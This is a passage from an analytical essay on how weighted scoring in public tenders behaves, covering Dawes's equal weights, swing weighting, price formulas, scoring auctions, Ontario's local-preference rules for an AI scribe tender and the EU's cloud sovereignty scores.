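The balanced bid loses even though neither rival is better on both criteria. On a graph of accuracy against security, it lies below the straight line between its two rivals, and a bid below that line never has the highest weighted sum. A bid scoring 55 on both criteria would lie above the line and win if the weights were equal.

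A weighted sum is easier to justify when buyers can mix options. If a buyer could purchase half of one product and half of another, the mixture would score (50, 50), and rejecting the balanced bid would be right. An investor can mix shares and bonds this way, but a hospital cannot combine half of an accurate scribe with half of a secure one.

A sensible buyer might reject all three bids, since 45 out of 100 is a low score. But a buyer who has promised the contract to the highest total must give it to one of the two unusable products.

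### When one failure makes the other merits worthless

Decision theorists have worked out when scores can legitimately be added together. The classic reference is Keeney and Raiffa's 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, which covers trade-offs between objectives that share no common unit. The main condition is mutual preferential independence, which the Government Analysis Function defines as meaning that the trade-off between any two criteria must not depend on how well an option does on a third. According to its guide, the weighted sum is valid only when this condition holds.

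Bouyssou and colleagues describe a simple test, which is to change a score that two options share on some criterion and see whether anyone's preference between the options flips. In their example of a failure, many people prefer white wine with fish and red with meat, so nobody can put a fixed value on the wine's colour without knowing what food it goes with.

AI scribes can fail the same test. Suppose one scribe has 40 note templates and costs $200 a month, while another has five templates and costs $100. If both write accurate notes, a doctor may well pay for the extra templates because they save time. If both are so inaccurate that the doctor has to rewrite every note, the templates are useless and the cheaper scribe is better. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this reversal. The two scribes have equal accuracy scores in each case, so those scores cancel out and the same scribe wins both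 times.

The theoretical objection to scoring a critical quality like any other is that its failure can make a product's other merits worthless. The value of those merits then depends on whether the failure occurs, so the condition for adding scores no longer holds. The guide suggests treating it as a warning sign when a person won't state a preference because "it depends" on another criterion. A doctor asked how much good templates are worth would probably say it depends on whether the notes are right.

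Buyers can sometimes fix the problem by redefining the criteria, which the guide describes as simpler than replacing the sum. A province could merge accuracy and templates into one criterion, such as the minutes a doctor saves per visit after correcting the note. This would work well for templates, but it would not count a wrong drug that the doctor fails to notice, because the doctor spends no time correcting it.

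Independence alone also doesn't justify adding raw scores. In a weighted sum of raw scores, improving a scribe's accuracy from 0 to 20 adds the same amount to the total as improving it from 80 to 100, although a scribe that scores 20 is still useless. Adding scores also requires an assumption about how strongly people prefer one level to another. *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022) points out that some published applications justify adding by independence without mentioning this second assumption.

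A buyer can convert the raw scores to a fairer scale, for instance by giving zero to any scribe that scores below 60. However, a zero can take away no more than the criterion's weight, so in Ontario even the harshest conversion could not have removed more than 4% of the total. A buyer could also allow negative scores, but a penalty too large for other scores to offset would in effect be a more complicated way to set a floor.

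### The case for simple sums

The evidence that simple sums work is nonetheless impressive. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared experts' predictions with those of formulas that just add up a few relevant numbers. Most of the formulas did not use carefully chosen weights. The simplest put every variable on a common scale and weighted them all equally.

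The table gives the correlations between predictions and outcomes in five studies. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The last column is for formulas whose weights researchers fitted to one set of cases and tested on others.

| What people predicted | Average judge | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a patient was neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
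| Graduate students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Graduate students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

Equal weights beat the average judge every time, and beat the fitted weights in three of the four studies that tested both. Dawes argues that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. The exact weights often matter little, because many different weightings produce similar rankings. Daniel Kahneman later concluded, in a passage that Cook (2013) quotes in *Robustness of equal weights*, that a formula with equal weights is likely to predict new cases about as well as one with fitted weights.

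Dawes also describes a public decision that resembles a tender. In 1974 the Denver police wanted to switch to hollow-point bullets, and civil liberties groups objected. Kenneth Hammond and Leonard Adelman asked policymakers what a bullet should achieve and had ballistics experts rate the available bullets on each aim. The policymakers could not agree on weights, so the researchers weighted the aims equally. They found a bullet that stopped attackers better than the standard one and was less likely to cause serious injury or endanger bystanders. The city council and the other parties accepted it.

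Outsiders can also check a weighted sum. When Dawes proposed a points system for sharing out cuts to fellowships, a committee at the University of Oregon told him that "you can't systemize human judgment". Six months later it adopted one, having realised that it could not defend cuts based on intuition. Public buyers have even more reason to want a published formula, because they must justify their decisions to losing bidders and sometimes to courts.

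Equal weights would even have helped in the invented tender. With 25% on each criterion, D wins with 73.75 and A comes second with 72.5. D also wins if the buyer first puts the scores on a common scale, as Dawes recommends. The province would get a scribe that scores 85 for accuracy but 30 for paperwork, so it would have swapped one weakness for another.

Dawes's evidence is a good reason not to replace scoring with a committee's general impressions, but a much weaker reason to let a sum decide whether a product is fit for use. This is partly because Dawes sets a condition similar to Keeney and Raiffa's, that each variable's relationship to the outcome should be approximately independent of the other variables' values. Higher grades suggest a better student whatever the test scores are, but more templates do not make a scribe better if its notes are wrong.

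An equally weighted sum matched the ellipses' values almost perfectly, even though those values came from multiplying characteristics together. The experimenters' formula was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, for size, eccentricity and greyness, so an ellipse with a zero on one characteristic still gets some value from the other two. If a single failure makes a product worthless, its value is closer to *ijk*, which is zero whenever any one of the three is. The experiment therefore shows that sums approximate mild interactions well, but it did not test an interaction in which one failure removes all the value.

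Dawes's defence of weighted sums is also about choosing the best of a group. When critics objected that his correlations didn't account for the consequences of mistakes, he replied that most social decisions are comparative, such as which students to admit or which bullet to buy. An approved-supplier list is different because officials may approve every bid or none.

A high correlation also describes performance over many cases, which suits a hospital that diagnoses hundreds of patients. Dawes recalls a veterans' hospital that dropped a diagnostic formula because it made obvious errors, even though the formula outperformed clinicians. He thought this a poor reason, and for diagnosis he was surely right, since the clinicians made more errors. But a province that buys one scribe for all its clinics has only one case, so an obvious error is a good reason to look again before signing.

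The claim that weights hardly matter applies when the criteria are not negatively correlated. In the invented tender, locality and accuracy have a correlation of about −0.7, and the choice of weights decides the winner. Selection alone can create a negative correlation. Dawes notes that this happens among admitted students, since those with weak grades usually got in because they were strong in something else. The same should be true of an approved-supplier list, where a product with poor accuracy can only have passed because it scored well on other criteria.

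Dawes's advice was to "know what variables to look at and then know how to add". Ontario's evaluators added scores for a vendor's local ownership and headquarters, which may be legitimate policy goals but are not obvious signs of a good medical note. Research showing that sums are robust does not make these variables relevant to the quality of the notes.

Thierry, a Belgian student who raced cars, sensibly combined the two approaches when choosing a car, in an example from the book by Bouyssou and colleagues. From a shortlist of 14, he rejected six for poor brakes or road-holding, because a powerful engine is no use in a race if the car cannot stop or hold the road. He then weighed price against acceleration among the better cars, without considering brakes again, and chose a Peugeot.

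The book later applies a weighted sum to all 14 cars, with rough weights meant to reflect Thierry's tastes. The Peugeot came second, just behind a Nissan, and the top six had all passed his check of the brakes and road-holding, so the sum would have done no harm if he were choosing one car. But he had rejected the cars ranked seventh, ninth, tenth and eleventh as unsafe, so a list of ten approved cars would have included three that he was not willing to race.

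## What a weight does to the ranking and to vendors' choices

A buyer states the weight of each criterion before any bids arrive. A criterion's actual influence on the ranking, called its effective weight, depends on both its stated weight and how far apart the bids score on it. Weights can also change the bids themselves, because vendors read them before deciding what to offer.

### Stated and effective weights

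Suppose three new companies bid for the city's housing chatbot, and their chatbots answer questions equally well. The last column of the table shows each weight multiplied by the gap between the best and worst scores, a simple measure of effective weight.

| | Weight | Bid D | Bid E | Bid F | Weight × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Price | 0.30 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.03 |
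| Security | 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| Vendor experience | 0.10 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| **Total** | 1.00 | 0.80 | **0.83** | 0.81 | |

Bid E wins even though it is the most expensive and the least secure. On the first three criteria alone, the bids would rank D, F, E. Vendor experience reverses that order with only 10% of the weight. E would still win if the city raised the weight of correct answers to 90% and reduced the other weights in proportion.

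A low effective weight is harmless if the three chatbots really are equally good, because the city then loses nothing by choosing on other grounds. Scores become misleading when evaluators give the same 4 out of 5 to a chatbot that gets 5% of answers wrong and one that gets 15% wrong, or when a trivial difference produces a wide gap in scores. The averages in the Ontario audit are not enough to work out the effective weights of domestic presence and accuracy.

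Much of the evidence on effective weights comes from published rankings of universities and countries, which use the same weighted sum. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011), in *Ratings and rankings*, measured a criterion's influence as the share of the variation in total scores that would disappear, on average, if its value were fixed. In their example, a dean gives equal weight to publications, teaching and administrative work. If publication scores have seven times the variance of each of the other two, publications account for 78% of the variation in the totals.

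Putting the scores on a common scale doesn't fully solve the dean's problem. If people who teach well also tend to do well at administration, with a correlation of 0.7, teaching and administration each have nearly three times the influence of publications. The same could happen in a tender with several criteria that favour large, established companies.

Real rankings show similar gaps between stated weight and actual influence. In the 2008 Times Higher Education ranking, the ratio of teachers to students had a stated weight of 20% but only 9% of the total influence. The United Nations' 2009 Human Development Index gave its four indicators weights from 11% to 33%, yet all four had roughly equal influence because they rise and fall together. Paruolo and colleagues call such weights "little more than cosmetic". They also looked for weights that would produce the stated importance in five indices,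 but in four of them no set of positive weights would.

These indices cover dozens or hundreds of countries and universities, while a tender may attract four bids, so the same statistics would be much rougher. A buyer also can't see how the scores vary until the bids are in, when it is too late to change the weights. Before publishing the weights, though, it can test them on past or invented bids.

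### Weighting the step from worst to best

Decision analysts can use swing weighting to take the spread of scores into account. *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, a supplement to the UK Treasury's Green Book that the government updated in May 2024, explains the method for policy options. Participants compare the step from the worst option to the best on each criterion and decide which step matters most. They give that criterion 100 points, give another criterion 50 if its step matters half as much, and then convert the points to percentages.

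In the guide's example, safety is very important in a family car, but it should get little weight if all the shortlisted cars are about equally safe. In the chatbot tender, officials would have to ask whether the step from 0.2 to 1.0 on vendor experience matters more than the differences in price and security, and they may well decide that it does not.

Swing weighting matters most when the buyer stretches each scale so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 10. Monat (2009), in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*, gives the example of someone choosing between cars priced at $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. Price gets 70% of the weight, and fuel economy, performance and style get 10% each. After stretching, the $200 difference between the cheapest and most expensive cars is worth seven points out of ten. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, beats the most expensive,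 an Accord, by 7 to 3, even though the Accord is better on the other three criteria.

In theory, the buyer should scale each weight by the share of the original range that the options cover. That would cut the weight of price from 70% to 18%, and the Accord would win 8.2 to 1.8.

In experiments, people don't shrink the weights nearly enough. Fischer (1995), in *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, compared three ways of asking for weights. On an index where 0 means no adjustment for the range and 1 means the full adjustment the theory requires, Monat lists Fischer's results as 0.12 when people rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weighting, and 0.63 to 0.78 when people said how much of one quality they would trade for another. von Nitzsch and Weber (1993), in *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, also found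 that people adjusted too little, with an average of 0.34.

At an index of 0.62, the adjustment lowers the weight of price in the car example only to 51%, and the Cavalier still wins by 5.1 to 4.9.

Sun, Kroesen and Rezaei (2026) found another bias in *Anchoring Bias in the Tradeoff Procedure Within Multi-Attribute Value Theory*. They asked 336 people about choosing an apartment, and the resulting weights depended on which criterion the questions used as a reference point. The paper also cites experiments in which swing weighting gave minor criteria too much weight and major ones too little. Much of this research concerns apartments, cars and exam grades, so procurement officers might be less biased. But a buyer should probably not treat the difference between a 25% weight and a 30% weight as a precise measure of its priorities.

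Swing weighting is also hard to use in tenders, because the buyer must publish the weights before it knows the worst and best bids. Monat suggests fixing the ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst values the buyer can reasonably imagine. If a television scores 10 points at $4,000 and none at $6,000, sets costing $5,050 and $5,200 score 4.75 and 4, instead of the 10 and 0 they would score if their own prices set the ends of the scale. This suits public tenders well, although a buyer that knows little about the market may choose the wrong ends.

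### How price formulas change the weight of price

Stilger, Siderius and Van Raaij (2017), in *A Comparative Study of Formulas for Choosing the Economically Most Advantageous Tender*, collected 38 formulas for combining price and quality. They tested most of these formulas on 382 public tenders from 2011 and 2012. The choice of formula often did not change the winner, but some pairs of formulas produced different winners in more than a third of the tenders.

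The city's first chatbot tender used the lowest-price formula, which divides the lowest price by the bid's price. The spread formula, also common, is (highest price − bid's price) ÷ (highest price − lowest price).

In one of the tenders, a bid at €1.97 scored 0.29 for quality and a rival at €2.05 scored 0.75. Under the lowest-price formula, their price scores are 1 and 0.96. The cheaper bid's lead on price is so small that it wins only if price has more than 92% of the weight. Under the spread formula, the price scores are 1 and 0, and the cheaper bid wins once price has 32% of the weight. At a stated price weight of 40%, a buyer using the spread formula would therefore save eight cents by accepting a bid with less than half the rival's quality score.

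The lowest-price formula has a different flaw. The value it gives to quality changes with the price. Stilger and colleagues describe a tender for office printers in which price has 70% of the weight and three equally weighted quality criteria share the rest. A bid that meets none of the three at €180,000 gets the same total as bids that meet one at €210,000, two at €252,000 or all three at €315,000. The first criterion a vendor meets is therefore worth €30,000, the second €42,000 and the third €63,000.

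Under the lowest-price formula, the price score falls more and more slowly as the price rises and never reaches zero. A vendor whose lead on quality is worth more than all the points for price can therefore charge any price and still win. Stilger and colleagues tested this by giving quality 80% of the weight and multiplying the winner's price by 50. The bid still won in about 10% of the tenders.

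The law firm BTO (2016) describes a tender in which quality had 75% of the weight and price had 25%. The bid with the lowest quality won by more than 16 points because the formula scored prices relative to one another. Its closest rival would have needed about 72 of the 75 quality points to win.

### When a withdrawal changes the winner

Suppose a city gives price and quality half the weight each and uses the lowest-price formula. Vendor Z comes last and then withdraws, so the city recalculates the scores.

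| Vendor | Price | Quality score | Price score with Z | Total with Z | Price score without Z | Total without Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | £200,000 | 0.90 | 0.375 | **0.64** | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Y | £150,000 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 1.00 | **0.86** |
| Z | £75,000 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.60 | – | – |

Removing Z from the tender moves the contract from X to Y, although neither has changed its bid. Price scores are proportional to the lowest bid. With Z's £75,000 bid included, X and Y are 0.125 apart on price. Without it, the lowest bid is £150,000 and the gap doubles to 0.25, enough to outweigh X's lead of 0.18 on quality. Z's low bid had in effect halved the weight of price in the comparison between X and Y.

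*Random Effects of Scoring Price in a Tender Evaluation* (2015), a note from the barristers at Monckton Chambers, works through the reverse case, in which a new low bid moves the contract from one strong bidder to another.

Such reversals seem to be rare. Stilger and colleagues removed one bid at a time from the 315 tenders that had at least three bids. Under the lowest-price formula, removing a losing bid changed the winner in 0.07% of cases. When they removed the winner, the second-place bid failed to move up to first in 1.9% of cases. These figures don't rule out deliberate manipulation, where a vendor arranges for a friendly company to submit a bid that hurts a rival's score.

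A Dutch municipality's winning supplier turned out to lack a feature it had promised. When the municipality recalculated the scores without that supplier, the third-placed company overtook the second-placed one. The company that had been second sued and lost, because every bidder had known the formula. On appeal the court again accepted the formula, but said the municipality should have made clear in advance whether it would recalculate.

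A buyer can avoid these reversals by scoring each price against a fixed amount, though it then needs a good idea of market prices before the bids arrive. The UK's Government Commercial Function advises buyers to use relative price scoring only for a specific business reason that senior officials have approved, according to the law firm Shakespeare Martineau.

### How much quality a vendor offers

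Economists model this kind of tender as a scoring auction, in which vendors choose both a price and a level of quality. *Design Competition through Multidimensional Auctions* (Che, 1993) set out the standard model, and *Properties of scoring auctions* (Asker and Cantillon, 2008) extended it to vendors whose costs differ in several ways. In both, a vendor raises quality until the cost of a small further increase equals the reward for it in the scoring rule.

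Suppose the city scores price as 1 − *p*/*M*, where *p* is the price and *M* is £200,000. Write *wₚ* for the weight of price, *wₐ* for the weight of accuracy and *q* for the accuracy score. Since the exchange rate between two criteria is the ratio of their weights, and a full unit of price score is worth *M*, a vendor can charge

*b* = *wₐM*/*wₚ*

more for each unit of accuracy and keep the same total. If accuracy costs the vendor *kq²*, it chooses *q* to maximise *bq* − *kq²*. The reward for a little more accuracy is *b* and the cost is 2*kq*, so the best choice is

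*q* = *b*/(2*k*).

With weights of 0.30 for accuracy and 0.50 for price, *b* is £120,000. A vendor with *k* = £100,000 then chooses an accuracy of 0.6, which costs it £36,000. If the city moves 0.10 of weight from vendor experience to accuracy, *b* rises to £160,000, and the vendor spends £64,000 to reach 0.8.

The formula for *q* does not include the total that the vendor needs to win, so stiffer competition makes the vendor cut its price but does not change the quality it offers. Asker and Cantillon show this for any rule in which price enters linearly.

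Some buyers state the reward in money from the start. By 2003, 38 US states were scoring bids for large highway projects by adding a charge to the builder's price for each day of construction, based on the value of the time drivers would lose.

In the model, vendors can adjust quality for each contract. That is realistic for road builders, but less so for a company selling an existing AI product. Before the deadline, such a company can cut its price or prepare more documents more easily than it can halve its error rate. In the short run, weights on accuracy probably affect which products win more than they improve any product.

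### Why a buyer might reward quality less than it values it

Che showed that a buyer who can commit to a scoring rule often does better by rewarding quality less than they value it.

Suppose the city scores only price and accuracy, and full accuracy is worth £120,000 to it. Two vendors bid. Accuracy *q* costs one of them £100,000 × *q*² and the other £150,000 × *q*², but the city does not know which is which. The lower-cost vendor wins by just beating the best offer its rival can afford to make, and keeps the difference as profit. The table shows the results under three rewards.

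| Reward for full accuracy | Accuracy of winner | Winner's cost | Winner's profit | Price paid | Net benefit to city |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| £120,000 | 0.60 | £36,000 | £12,000 | £48,000 | £24,000 |
| £90,000 | 0.45 | £20,250 | £6,750 | £27,000 | **£27,000** |
| £60,000 | 0.30 | £9,000 | £3,000 | £12,000 | £24,000 |

When the city lowers the reward from £120,000 to £90,000, it gets a less accurate chatbot but is £3,000 better off overall. The low-cost vendor's advantage matters less when both vendors aim for lower quality, so that vendor has to accept a smaller profit. If the city lowers the reward too far, the loss of quality outweighs the saving.

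The argument holds only if some vendors can improve quality more cheaply than others. *Scoring and Favoritism in Optimal Procurement Design* (2024) finds that the buyer should reward quality at its full value if investing in quality costs every vendor the same. When vendors differ in several ways, the best rule is more complicated, but *Procurement when price and quality matter* (Asker and Cantillon, 2010) finds that simple scoring auctions can still capture much of the available gain.

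### Why the argument does not apply to a list

Che's result does not justify giving accuracy a low weight on an approved-supplier list with a pass mark, because vendors in the model compete for a single contract. A vendor that reaches the pass mark on a list doesn't have to beat a rival, so a lower reward for quality doesn't reduce its profit in the way that saved the city money. Ontario's tender also gave price so few points that vendors had little reason to lower their prices in return.

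A vendor that only wants to get on a list looks for the cheapest way to reach the pass mark. Suppose the pass mark is a weighted score of 0.60, and the only criteria are accuracy, with 20% of the weight, and customer support, with 80%. If a score of *q* on either criterion costs *kq²*, the vendor spends least by making its scores proportional to the weights, so it aims for 0.18 on accuracy and 0.71 on support. If the buyer raises accuracy's weight to 40% and lowers support's to 60%, the vendor aims for 0.46 on accuracy and 0.69 on support.

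In this example the weights still influence what the vendor offers, but quality beyond the pass mark does not help it in the tender. The vendor may have other reasons to improve its product, since it still has to attract customers once it is on the list.

Asker and Cantillon (2008) also prove that a buyer does better with a scoring auction than by taking the cheapest bid that meets minimum quality standards. Under minimum standards alone, vendors have no reason to exceed the minimum, even when they could do so at little cost. This is a good argument for scoring quality, but not against adding minimum standards to a scoring auction, because the auction would still reward quality above the minimum.

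### How real vendors have responded

The most direct evidence comes from contracts to help unemployed and disabled people find work. Koning and van de Meerendonk (2014), in *The impact of scoring weights on price and quality outcomes*, used changes in the weights over time while the types of jobseekers stayed similar. The buyer scored bidders on price, reputation, a description of their methods and the share of people they expected to place in jobs.

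When the quality criteria carried more weight, vendors asked for higher prices, as the theory predicts. Higher weights on reputation and methods also led to more people finding work, so the buyer got better results along with the higher prices. In an earlier version of the paper, Koning and van de Meerendonk (2012) report that prices rose most among first-time bidders.

Stilger and colleagues cite work on the Italian government's purchases of IT services suggesting that vendors may compete harder on price when they can predict their scores. That would be another reason to score prices against a fixed amount.

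Neither study is about AI. The employment study is still encouraging for buyers who want to put more weight on quality, but its vendors could redesign their service for each contract. A company with a finished AI product may respond more slowly, or only by changing its price.

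## Points for local presence

Ontario gave 30% of the points in its AI scribe tender to domestic presence, so a vendor with no domestic presence could pass only with full marks on everything else. Governments have several reasons to prefer local suppliers, and a vendor that satisfies one may not satisfy the others.

### What "local" can mean

A buyer that rewards local vendors may want to create jobs and build up an industry. It may want to keep its data under domestic law, or avoid depending on a supplier that a foreign government or company controls. It may also want technicians who can arrive the same day, or a product that suits local users. An AI scribe used in Ontario, for example, would need to recognize local accents and Canadian drug names and comply with the province's health privacy rules.

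| Aim | What a buyer could measure | What a local headquarters shows |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs and industry | Wages and research spending in the province | A little, since most staff may work elsewhere |
| Data under domestic law | Where the vendor and its subcontractors keep data, and whose courts can demand it | Very little |
| Freedom from foreign control | Who owns the vendor, and who could cut off its model or cloud service | Something about the vendor, nothing about its suppliers |
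| On-site support | Guaranteed response times, trained staff within reach | A little |
| Fitness for local users | Error rates on local speech and drug names | Almost nothing |

A hypothetical AI scribe company has its head office and 12 staff in Toronto, rents its language model from a Californian company and answers support requests from abroad. A rival has its head office in Copenhagen but employs 60 people in Ontario, who install the software in clinics and test it on local speech. Points for a local head office would favour the Toronto company, although its rival does more for local jobs, support and users.

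Keeping data under local control is the aim that buyers most easily confuse with having a local address. Under the US CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid order can require a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, even if the data is stored in another country. In June 2025 Anton Carniaux, a legal director at Microsoft France, told a French Senate inquiry that the company could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's agreement. If an American company runs a data centre in Toronto, storing data there therefore doesn't put it beyond the reach of foreign courts, even if the supplier is a Canadian scribe company that rents space in the centre.

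A domestic vendor can also serve domestic users badly. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, Koenecke and colleagues (2020) tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, all headquartered in the United States, on interviews with Americans. On average, the systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a great deal since then.

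### Ontario's domestic criteria

Ontario's general policy of rewarding local suppliers covers purchases from office furniture to software. The current version is the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement's *Building Ontario Businesses Initiative* (2026), a guide for buyers dated 31 March. For open tenders worth at least $368,000, the ministry recommends that "weighted domestic criteria" make up 25% to 45% of the total score. Buyers should use these criteria only if an Ontario business exists in the market.

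The ministry lists nine types of criteria. Three of them (local benefit, local knowledge, and local materials or content) should carry no more than 5%, but the wording leaves it unclear whether this is 5% each or 5% together. Even at 5% each, they total only 15%, so a buyer needs at least another 10% from the other six types to reach the bottom of the recommended range. Those six are supply chain security, business responsiveness, transport costs and emissions, environmental standards, intellectual property and labour standards.

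Most of these criteria have little to do with where a company is from. A Danish vendor can promise to fix a breakdown within four hours, and the labour criterion is whether a bidder meets Ontario's employment standards wherever it produces its goods. The list shows the different aims of local buying more clearly than a single heading such as "domestic presence" would.

It is less suited to AI because the ministry wrote it mainly for physical goods. The sample questions cover how far goods will travel and whether the product comes from renewable resources, neither of which makes much sense for an AI scribe that doctors download. A software buyer that drops the irrelevant criteria may struggle to fill 25% of the score with the rest.

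The guide includes a before-and-after example of how to make room for domestic criteria.

| Criterion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | 25% | 15% |
| Knowledge | 15% | 15% |
| Project approach | 15% | 10% |
| Customer service | 10% | 10% |
| Compliance with Ontario's accessibility law | 5% | 5% |
| Price | 30% | 20% |
| Environment and sustainability (new) | – | 10% |
| Business responsiveness (new) | – | 10% |
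| Local benefits (new) | – | 5% |

The 25 new points come from experience, project approach and price. Taking weight from price makes every domestic point worth more money. Suppose two bids are equal except for price and local benefits, and the buyer uses the lowest-price formula. If price counts for 20% of the score, a vendor with all 5 points for local benefits can charge a third more than a rival with none and still tie. At the previous 30%, the vendor could charge only 20% more.

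A vendor that earned all 25 domestic points could win at any price against a rival that earned none, because price carries only 20 points. This case is extreme, since the rival would probably earn some points for a decent environmental policy and quick support. But the guide contains no warning that a 5-point criterion can cost buyers a third of the price.

Under the ministry's method for smaller purchases, buyers either invite only local firms or raise a local firm's total score by 10%. In the ministry's example, a company from Midland, Ontario, scores 87 and an out-of-province company scores 91. The adjustment raises the Midland company's score to 95.7, so it wins. A firm counts as an Ontario business if it has its head office or at least 250 full-time employees in the province. The Toronto scribe company with 12 staff would qualify, but its Danish rival with 60 would not.

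### Did the policy produce the 30% weight?

Two earlier editions of the guide, the ministry's *Building Ontario Businesses Initiative* (July 2024) and its September 2024 edition, were current in the months around the scribe tender. Both recommend the same 25% to 45% range and 5% cap. Supply Ontario's 30% falls near the bottom of that range, so the policy is a likely explanation for the weight. This is an inference from the numbers, which neither the auditor nor the agency has documented.

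The policy also did not require Supply Ontario to award points for location. In 2024, for purchases above the international trade agreement threshold of $353,300, buyers had to use at least one of three strategies where feasible. They could award points for domestic criteria, give preference to businesses from Canada and its trading partners, or, for purchases of $50 million or more, require economic benefits for the province.

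The criteria Supply Ontario rewarded also fit the guide less well than the 30% does. If the agency counted local partnerships as local benefit and experience in the province as local knowledge, the cap would have limited each to 26.5 points. Ownership, corporate presence and headquarters, which made up the rest of domestic presence, would then have carried at least 106 of the 159 points, and none of the three is on the ministry's list. Buyers may add their own criteria, but the guide says these should be clearly relevant to what they are buying, and it is doubtful that a scribe company's head office is.

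### The 2026 directive

Ontario has since made the policy stricter. Management Board of Cabinet's *Buy Ontario Procurement Directive* requires ministries, hospitals, universities and most other public bodies to follow the guide. It took effect on 13 April 2026, as the lawyers Scorgie and Gaulton (2026) explain in *Here's the Drill*. For purchases of $368,000 or more, domestic criteria were previously one option among several. Buyers must now use them wherever feasible and also give preference to businesses from Ontario's trading partners.

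The directive limits domestic criteria to 35% of the score for capital infrastructure, such as buildings and trains, but the limit does not cover information technology. An Ontario hospital can therefore give these criteria more weight when it buys software that writes medical records than when it builds a new wing.

The directive also excludes most US businesses from new purchases. A company counts as American if it has fewer than 250 full-time employees in Canada and either it or its controlling parent company has its head office in the United States. Buyers can make an exception if the American company is the only viable source and the purchase cannot wait, or if at least 90% of the staff delivering a service will be in Canada. A senior official must approve either exception.

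This rule may work well enough as retaliation in a trade dispute, but it is a poor way to reduce American control over AI. Microsoft, Google and Amazon all have far more than 250 employees in Canada, so the rule lets in the largest American technology companies and keeps out small ones. It also applies to the business and not to the model inside its product, so a Toronto company can sell a scribe that depends entirely on an American model. Buyers may take a company's word that it is not a US business. The rule does not apply to existing approved-supplier lists, so doctors can keep using Ontario's scribe list.

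### What trade agreements allow

The dollar thresholds in Ontario's policy follow its trade agreements. Below the domestic threshold, buyers can favour Ontario companies over those from other provinces. Between the domestic and international thresholds, they can favour Canadian companies over foreign ones. Above the international threshold, they generally have to treat suppliers from Canada's trading partners as they treat Canadian ones. Those partners include the EU, Britain, Japan and Australia.

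Under the World Trade Organization's Agreement on Government Procurement, a buyer making a covered purchase may not treat one locally established supplier worse than another because of foreign ownership. The buyer also may not take account of "offsets", which are conditions that encourage local development, such as domestic content or local investment. Canada's agreement with the EU has similar rules, and the Canadian Free Trade Agreement restricts preferences for one province's suppliers over another's.

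Points for fast repairs or tested continuity plans are fairly safe under such rules because any bidder can earn them, but points for ownership or headquarters are much harder to defend. Whether the agreements covered the scribe tender depends on its estimated value and various exceptions, but the Ministry of Public and Business Service Delivery and Procurement tells buyers to consult trade lawyers before using domestic criteria. The ministry's list of trading partners still includes the United States, for purchasing by 37 states, although the directive now excludes most US businesses.

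### Europe's cloud sovereignty scores

The European Commission has tried to measure foreign control directly. It published its Cloud Sovereignty Framework in October 2025 for a tender to supply EU institutions with cloud services worth up to €180 million over six years. The framework divides sovereignty into eight objectives.

| Objective | Main concern | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Where hardware and software come from | 20% |
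| Strategic | Ownership, investment and decision-making in the EU | 15% |
| Operational | Whether Europeans can run the service without foreign help | 15% |
| Technology | Open standards and freedom from lock-in | 15% |
| Legal and jurisdictional | Exposure to foreign laws and courts | 10% |
| Data and AI | Control over data and AI models | 10% |
| Security and compliance | Security operations and certification under EU control | 10% |
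| Environmental sustainability | Energy use and resilience | 5% |

Evaluators rate each bid from 0 to 4 on every objective. At 0, non-EU parties have full control. At 2, EU law applies and is enforceable, but important foreign dependencies remain. At 4, the service is completely under EU control. The Commission rejects any bid that falls below the minimum level on any objective, then uses a weighted total of the scores to help rank the rest.

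This combination is better than Ontario's single block of points in two ways. A provider that falls below the legal minimum because it is exposed to foreign courts cannot make up for it with European jobs. The Commission can also see which kind of dependence it is accepting, because it scores ownership, law and operations separately. Above the minimum levels, though, a strong supply chain can still offset weak control over AI models, and the supply chain score has twice the weight. The 5% for sustainability is also odd in a measure of sovereignty, since running a data centre on wind power instead of coal does not necessarily make it less exposed to foreign courts.

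In April 2026 the Commission made four awards. Luxembourg's Post Telecom won with the French companies OVHcloud and Clever Cloud, while Germany's STACKIT and France's Scaleway each won alone. The fourth award went to Belgium's Proximus, whose partners included Mistral and S3NS. S3NS is a subsidiary of the French defence company Thales and offers Google's cloud technology under French control, so a rule that banned foreign technology would have excluded it. Critics can reasonably ask how long S3NS's service would last if Google stopped updating the software, but the framework at least requires evaluators to consider that question.

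### Origin terms in US federal AI contracts

The US government has put its requirements in the contract rather than in the scoring criteria. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages purchasing for much of the federal government, spent most of 2026 rewriting a standard clause for AI. The clause's three main versions show how hard it is to define a domestic AI system.

The first, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defined American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States". The law firm Jenner & Block reported in *AI for GSA Contractors* that the draft banned foreign AI systems and any component that a non-US entity had made, developed or controlled. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), an industry group, objected that GSA had not defined "developed and produced". The complaint is fair, because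 a company might train a model in Virginia using code by researchers in London and an open-source library with contributors in forty countries.

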